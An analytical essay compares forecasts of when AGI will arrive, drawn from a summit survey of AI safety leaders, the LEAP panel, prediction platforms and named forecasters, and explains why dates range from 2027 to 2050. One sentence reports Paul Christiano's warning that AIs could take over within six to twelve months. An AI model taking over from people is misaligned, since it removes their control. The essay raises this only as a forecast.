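The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Its organizers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as one or more AI systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. As in the AI Impacts surveys, respondents were to consider whether such systems were feasible and ignore how quickly employers would adopt them.

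The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033, and 73% of respondents put that date at 2035 or earlier. The median date for a 25% chance, which 48 people estimated, was 2030. The latest date any of the 59 respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2045, which is earlier than the median LEAP expert's date.

Their definition includes physical work, which LEAP's leaves out. One respondent thought that more than a tenth of jobs need something like a human body, so automating over 90% of roles would require good robots. Another would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. If that difference is typical, their median for a milestone closer to LEAP's would be between 2030 and 2032, which widens the gap between the two groups.

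The early dates are probably due in large part to who attended the summit. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career around its dangers, and people who worry mainly about the harms of today's AI are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Fear of AI does not fully explain the early dates, though. Respondents who expected AGI sooner also tended to think a catastrophe more likely, but the correlation was only −0.25, so each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Since nearly everyone at the summit was worried to some degree, the correlation could be stronger in a broader group.

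### Prediction platforms

Metaculus counts a single system as "general AI" only if it passes four tests. Manifold uses the same rules and quotes the first test, a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio in which the judges try to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, average at least 90% on a broad knowledge test, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. LLMs already do well on knowledge and programming tests, so the date when a system passes all four probably depends on the conversation and model car tests.

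None of the four tests would take a person more than a few days. A system could pass them all and still be unable to run a project for six months, so in that respect the milestone is easier than LEAP's. The car test makes it harder in another, because LEAP requires no physical skill. Forecasters may not follow the rules closely, and some probably give a date for AGI as they imagine it.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved back and forth. In early 2025 it was April 2030. In February 2026 Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of pages about AI, recorded it as April 2033. By the middle of that year it was November 2030. Shifts of two or three years are therefore normal on this question.

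Manifold's 2036 is a mean, so it can be later than Metaculus's median of 2030 even if the two forecasts agree. For example, if the four equally likely quarters of Metaculus's distribution averaged 2027, 2030, 2034 and 2053, which would fit its published quartiles, its mean would be 2036 and its median still 2030. A few very late possibilities raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

Metaculus's forecasts on related questions are hard to reconcile. Forecasters there expect a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, in September 2027, and their median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28 months. Added together, these put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's date for general AI. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, a superintelligent system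 could presumably pass the model car test for general AI, so the forecasters probably understand these terms differently.

### Company leaders and other named forecasters

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but called for a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check. By December 2026, the predicted date was only months away.

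FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasters with at least two published estimates, including FutureSearch itself and the Metaculus community. All forecast roughly the same milestone, AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits this is a stretch for some. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a revision moved their date earlier.

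Such coordinated movement suggests that the forecasters respond to the same news, and often to each other. Agreement among 15 of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 15 independent forecasters. FutureSearch also points out that good forecasters should not be able to guess the direction of their next revision, because if they can, they should revise now.

More people moved their forecasts earlier after METR reported on Anthropic in November. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano warned that AIs could take over within six to 12 months, but it would be a mistake to enter this in the table as his median because it describes only what might happen.

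Forecasters generally moved to earlier AGI dates between 2023 and 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Ege Erdil and is one of the best-known forecasters with late dates, was an exception. But what counts as late has changed. FutureSearch's chart of medians, which includes both Besiroglu and Erdil, ends in 2046.

Some views don't fit in a table of dates. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Greg Brockman think AGI is already here, and the paper that proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence" rejects AGI as a milestone. A survey that asks for a future year can't properly record these answers, so its median describes only people who think AGI is a meaningful milestone that hasn't been reached.

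### Why the dates range from 2027 to 2050

**Definitions.** An SAR only has to be good at AI research, so it could exist before any AI can replace a lawyer. This explains part of the gap, but the AI Futures Project also gives a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and TED-AI has to beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard of skill than LEAP's 90th percentile. LEAP's AGI is harder in other ways, since it must be on sale at a limited price, cover every occupation, and convince most of the panel. A company might keep a TED-AI to itself for months before selling it, and the panel might argue for another year or two, but these delays are too short to explain a 23-year gap.

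The wording of the question may affect answers more than its requirements do. LEAP's question is about occupations, like AI Impacts' question on FAOL. That question drew much later dates than AI Impacts' question on HLMI, which is about tasks. A LEAP panelist asked about every occupation may likewise think of the hardest one and base their answer on it. Nobody has tested this by giving half the panel a version about tasks.

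**Conditions.** LEAP's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the date becomes about 2057, which widens the gap. The AI Futures Project's forecast instead assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 35%. LEAP's question doesn't assume the absence of a slowdown, so panelists who expect governments to intervene could reflect that in their dates.

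*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Their support for a slowdown makes forecasts that assume none less reliable, although companies and governments may ignore it. It does not indicate when these researchers expect AGI.

The estimates were made at different times. LEAP's panelists answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and before METR's report in November. That report had a large effect on the people who take such evidence most seriously. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR sooner than anyone else in his group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

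LEAP's experts might now give an earlier date too, but probably not 20 years earlier. Around the release of ChatGPT, AI researchers moved their date for HLMI 13 years earlier and their date for FAOL 48 years earlier. Each change cut the remaining wait by about a third. A similar cut would move LEAP's date from 2050 to about 2042, still nine years later than the AI safety leaders' date.

The panel has also been slow to revise its forecasts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Over those nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 11%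 of participants lowered their forecast by more than a full level, even though AI had exceeded most forecasts in the meantime.

The estimates of the AI safety leaders and LEAP's experts differ by 17 years, but the two groups answered within three months of each other, so new evidence explains little of the difference. Murphy and colleagues found that giving less weight to LEAP members with ties to effective altruism hardly changed the panel's results, which suggests that belonging to that movement is not enough to produce early dates. But the summit's participants were a much more selected group, because they had made AI risk their work. One cannot fully separate selection from disagreement here, because careful thought about the evidence may have led people both to this work and to early dates.

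The forecasters really disagree about how soon AGI would follow a capable software agent. The median LEAP expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Superforecasters expect this by 2028, and the public by 2037. So the experts foresee about 20 years between such an agent and AGI, but the AI Futures Project thinks the gap could be very short, because AI that does AI research would speed up later progress. Mowshowitz agrees that an SAR would quickly lead to AI that can do all digital work.

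Anyone who accepts that argument and expects an SAR by 2035 cannot also expect AGI in 2050, unless something stops people from using the SAR. The median LEAP expert must therefore expect an SAR much later or doubt that faster research would be enough. That doubt is reasonable, because automated researchers could still have to wait for experiments to finish and might lack records of how people do most jobs, since much of that knowledge has never been written down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes a similar dispute over whether AI is about to design and build its own successors.

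LEAP's experts also seem to expect less from AGI. They give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but on average only an 11% chance that AI will reach level 10 on the Richter scale by 2040. Many people who predict early dates for AGI think it would soon lead to superintelligence, which would surely belong at level 10.

Experts also disagree about what test scores mean. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median for AGI was at one point around 2031, and Erdil, who trusts the scores less. AI doing whole jobs for months without supervision would settle the disagreement, but more good results on the same kinds of test won't.

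### What each group is in a position to know

Company leaders and their staff have seen models that outsiders have not, and they know how much computing power they will have next year and which research is going well. Some of this information never becomes public, such as the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. But the leaders need investors and recruits, and most of their predictions whose dates have passed were too early. Their private knowledge covers AI but not other work, such as hospital administration.

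LEAP's economists and policy specialists are more likely to know how much of a job consists of tasks that no benchmark contains, which forecasters need to judge when the definition of AGI covers every occupation. But they are less likely to use the newest models heavily, and the panel as a whole greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. Superforecasters have little secret or technical knowledge. They are good at consistently using public evidence and past rates of change, but this helps less when the rate itself is changing.

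The AI safety leaders fall somewhere in between. Many follow the frontier closely and know people at the labs, so they may hear about progress months before it becomes public. They also read each other's work and go to the same meetings, so one person's mistake could easily spread to the rest. Metaculus, by contrast, has nearly 2,000 forecasters from many backgrounds but no check on what most of them know. They can revise their forecasts the day news arrives, while LEAP's panelists have to wait for the institute to ask again.

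Researchers such as LeCun and Sutton have spent decades on methods that most LLM developers never use, so they may see limits that others miss. Erdil has to think about which jobs AI can't do yet because his company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces for training AI.

None of the surveys asked when AGI would arrive *if LLMs stalled*, which is the forecast the redirection argument depends on. A few individuals have given estimates that come close. Byrnes thinks AGI will come from another paradigm, and his 2025 estimate runs from 2030 to 2050. Late that year, Ilya Sutskever estimated 5 to 20 years, or 2030 to 2045, for a system that learns as well as a human. LeCun's "at least a decade" means 2034 or later. Byrnes's and Sutskever's ranges both end before 2057, the median LEAP expert's unconditional date, even though neither expects LLMs alone to get there. But both are working on what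 should come after LLMs or have thought about it for years, and people who expected the next method to take 50 years would be less likely to spend their careers on it.
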